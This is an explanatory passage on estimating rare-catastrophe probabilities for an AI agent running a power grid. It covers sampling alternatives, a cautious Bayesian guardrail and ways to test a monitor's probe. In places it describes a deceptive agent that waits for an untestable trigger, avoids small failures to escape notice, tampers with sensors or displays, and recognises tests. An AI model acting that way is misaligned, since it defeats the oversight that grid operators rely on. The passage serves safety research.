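*Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how understanding a network could help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and analysis shows they are independent. If each holds in one situation in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate this, whereas direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸. The estimate relies on the conditions being independent. If one hidden fault makes all three hold together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

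The Alignment Research Center describes how an automated method could make this mistake. In its example, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no quantity in one layer, computes it again in the next, and checks whether the two results match, which they always do. A method that models each layer separately may treat the results as independent coin flips and estimate that they match half the time.

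Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating the probability that a particular token becomes a language model's top choice. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling gave the best results. It searches for inputs that favour the token, samples mostly from those, and gives each a lower weight to compensate.

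Importance sampling works only if a search can find inputs that produce the rare output. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of a cryptographic hash function, for example, even though the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Wu and Hilton therefore tried a second method that needs no such search. It splits each hidden state before the last layer into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 hidden states into about four billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling.

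Parulekar and Liu divide the rare event into more common steps. They start with a population of hidden states, discard those furthest from producing the target token, copy and slightly vary the rest, and repeat. If one in ten states passes each of six rounds, the probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and each factor of 0.1 is easy to measure. With roughly equal penalties for errors in both directions, their method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate, so the company would probably prefer it.

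*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which uses no samples. It starts from statistics of the inputs, such as means and covariances, and calculates how each layer changes them. For an event with probability p, plain sampling with N samples has a typical relative error of 1/√(Np). When p is below 1/N, that error is over 100%, so guessing zero would be more accurate. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the new method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than 1/N.

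But the networks in this experiment had random weights and only four hidden layers. Wu and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only for such untrained networks, and a trained agent has a lot of structure that random networks lack. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to record this structure as training creates it and pass it to the estimator. It reports that the researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example and have only begun to work out how to handle real-world inputs. The Alignment Research Center has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

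If the methods worked on trained agents, the company could use them to check a monitor. A probe is also a computation on the network, so the company could define the rare event as "the reading is below 0.001 and the action causes a wide blackout" and estimate how often it happens. This would test the reading against consequences in the cases that matter most, but not against the agent's credence.

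The estimate's accuracy would still depend on the detector and the distribution. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless action in a million keeps every estimate at or above 10⁻⁶. The distribution is harder to get right, because a deceptive agent may be waiting for something that testers cannot produce. The Alignment Research Center's example is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the agent expects someone to solve one day.

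### Taking the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* uses theories about the world, rather than the agent's network, to estimate the probability of harm. Each theory gives a probability to every observation and to harm from every action. A predictor begins with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Because the true theory is unknown, the predictor takes the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain plausible.

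The predictor ranks the theories by their updated probability. It counts a theory as plausible if that probability is at least α times the combined probability of the theory and all those ranked above it. The following invented example has four theories about a firmware release.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of a wide blackout | Kept if α = 0.1 | Kept if α = 0.01 | Kept if α = 0.001 |
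|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as designed | 0.900 | 0.0001 | yes | yes | yes |
| Controllers restart slowly | 0.080 | 0.0005 | no | yes | yes |
| Restarts trip some lines | 0.015 | 0.02 | no | yes | yes |
| All controllers trip together | 0.005 | 0.05 | no | no | yes |
| Highest chance among those kept | | | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Averaging over all four theories gives a blackout probability of 0.00068, so the company would approve the update. With α at 0.01 or lower, the cautious method would block it.

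The paper proves when this highest value is a true upper bound. Let P(i*) be the prior probability of the true theory i*, and let δ be the chance of failure that the company accepts. If α is less than δ·P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ highest P(harm) among the theories kept

The proof starts from the fact that data from the true theory tend to support it, so the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never falls that low, its probability stays above α. Because the combined probability of any set of theories is at most 1, the true theory then always passes the test for being kept, and the highest value among the kept theories is at least the true theory's value.

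The bound's main weakness is that it depends on the true theory's prior. In the example, α = 0.01 guarantees the bound with 95% probability only if that prior is above 0.2. The company would also want δ to be well below 0.05, since a 5% chance that the bound fails could add far more risk than a threshold of 0.001 allows. Reducing δ to 0.001 requires α to be below 0.001 times the prior, which keeps many more theories. If the true theory isn't among those considered, its prior is zero and no α is small enough to guarantee the bound.

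The paper's experiment, in which an agent chose among options that could kill it, also shows that a more cautious guardrail can reduce the agent's reward. The options' rewards depended on one of 1,024 equally likely hidden rules, and the agent died if a reward was above a fixed level, so seeking reward conflicted with staying alive. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. With α close to 0, deaths were rare, but the guardrail rejected almost everything and the agent earned little. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averages over the theories. The true rule in this experiment was certain to be among the theories considered, which nobody can guarantee for a power grid.

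The cautious method has an advantage when records may be false. Suppose one theory predicts actual blackouts and another predicts recorded blackouts. As long as the recording equipment works, no data can distinguish the two theories, and an average would mix their predictions. With a small enough α, the predictor keeps both theories. If tampering with the equipment counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to freeze the control room's displays.

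The Scientist AI programme, which Yoshua Bengio leads, aims to build a predictor of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a design in which one part generates theories to explain the data and another uses them to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds the guardrail based on log-odds, with a margin for estimation error. The log-odds scale suits rare events because a margin of 2.3 covers a tenfold underestimate whether the true probability is 0.01 or 0.00001. A margin in plain probability would have to change with the size of the risk. Choosing the margin still requires knowing how wrong the predictor can be about events absent from its training data.

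The 2024 paper leaves other practical problems open. Updating the probabilities of all the theories and finding the most cautious plausible one would both take too much computation for a realistic world, and a theory that explains all the data may be too large to write down. The paper suggests using partial theories, like the stories people tell before a risky decision about what could go wrong. A neural network would have to approximate these calculations, and the proof doesn't cover the network's errors.

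### Can local outages stand in for a wide blackout?

The company has records of many local outages, and a wide blackout often begins as one. Suppose that 2% of updates make a controller fail, 5% of those failures cut off a district, and 1% of district outages spread into a wide blackout. Multiplying these gives a 0.00001 probability of a wide blackout per update. A reading that is well calibrated for controller failures and district outages would then seem somewhat trustworthy for wide blackouts.

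Splitting the event this way doesn't save any data if the company only watches its own grid. To show that at most 1% of district outages spread, it needs to see about 300 in a row that don't. At one district outage per 1,000 updates, that takes about 300,000 updates, as many as it would need to bound the blackout rate directly. The company saves data if it can start from the intermediate event, as Parulekar and Liu do when they copy the hidden states that have passed a level. In a simulator, it could start 300 runs with a district already cut off.

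Some blackouts happen without the milder stages. A release that makes every controller disconnect at midnight may cause no local outages beforehand. An agent that wants a blackout also has reason to avoid small failures, which would attract attention, so a long record without them could make the company trust it more. Milder harms are therefore better evidence about carelessness than about malice. The Alignment Research Center suggests estimating how often a model tampers with sensors in ways that people can detect, in the hope that even a model that tampers skilfully might get caught occasionally, perhaps once in a trillion attempts.

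The company could test the extrapolation on harms it can observe by fitting the monitor's scale on single controller failures and applying it unchanged to street outages, then to district outages. If the error in log-odds stayed about the same at each step, it would be more reasonable to expect a similar error for wide blackouts. If the monitor became more overconfident with each step, the trend would suggest a minimum for the safety margin. Reports of wide blackouts at other companies could show whether those blackouts passed through the same stages.

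Engineers could also build the probability into the test. On an isolated copy of the control network, they could give the agent firmware that draws a random number and disconnects every controller if the number falls below 0.001. The probability of a simulated wide blackout is then 0.001, and the agent can work this out from the code. Without running the firmware, the engineers could lower the threshold from 0.1 to 0.0001, check whether the reading falls with it, and score the reading with the Itakura–Saito loss. An agent might do well on this test but still misjudge faults whose probability isn't written in the code, and it might recognise the isolated network as a test. But if the reading didn't follow the built-in probability even here, the company would have good reason not to trust it at 0.001 on the real grid.
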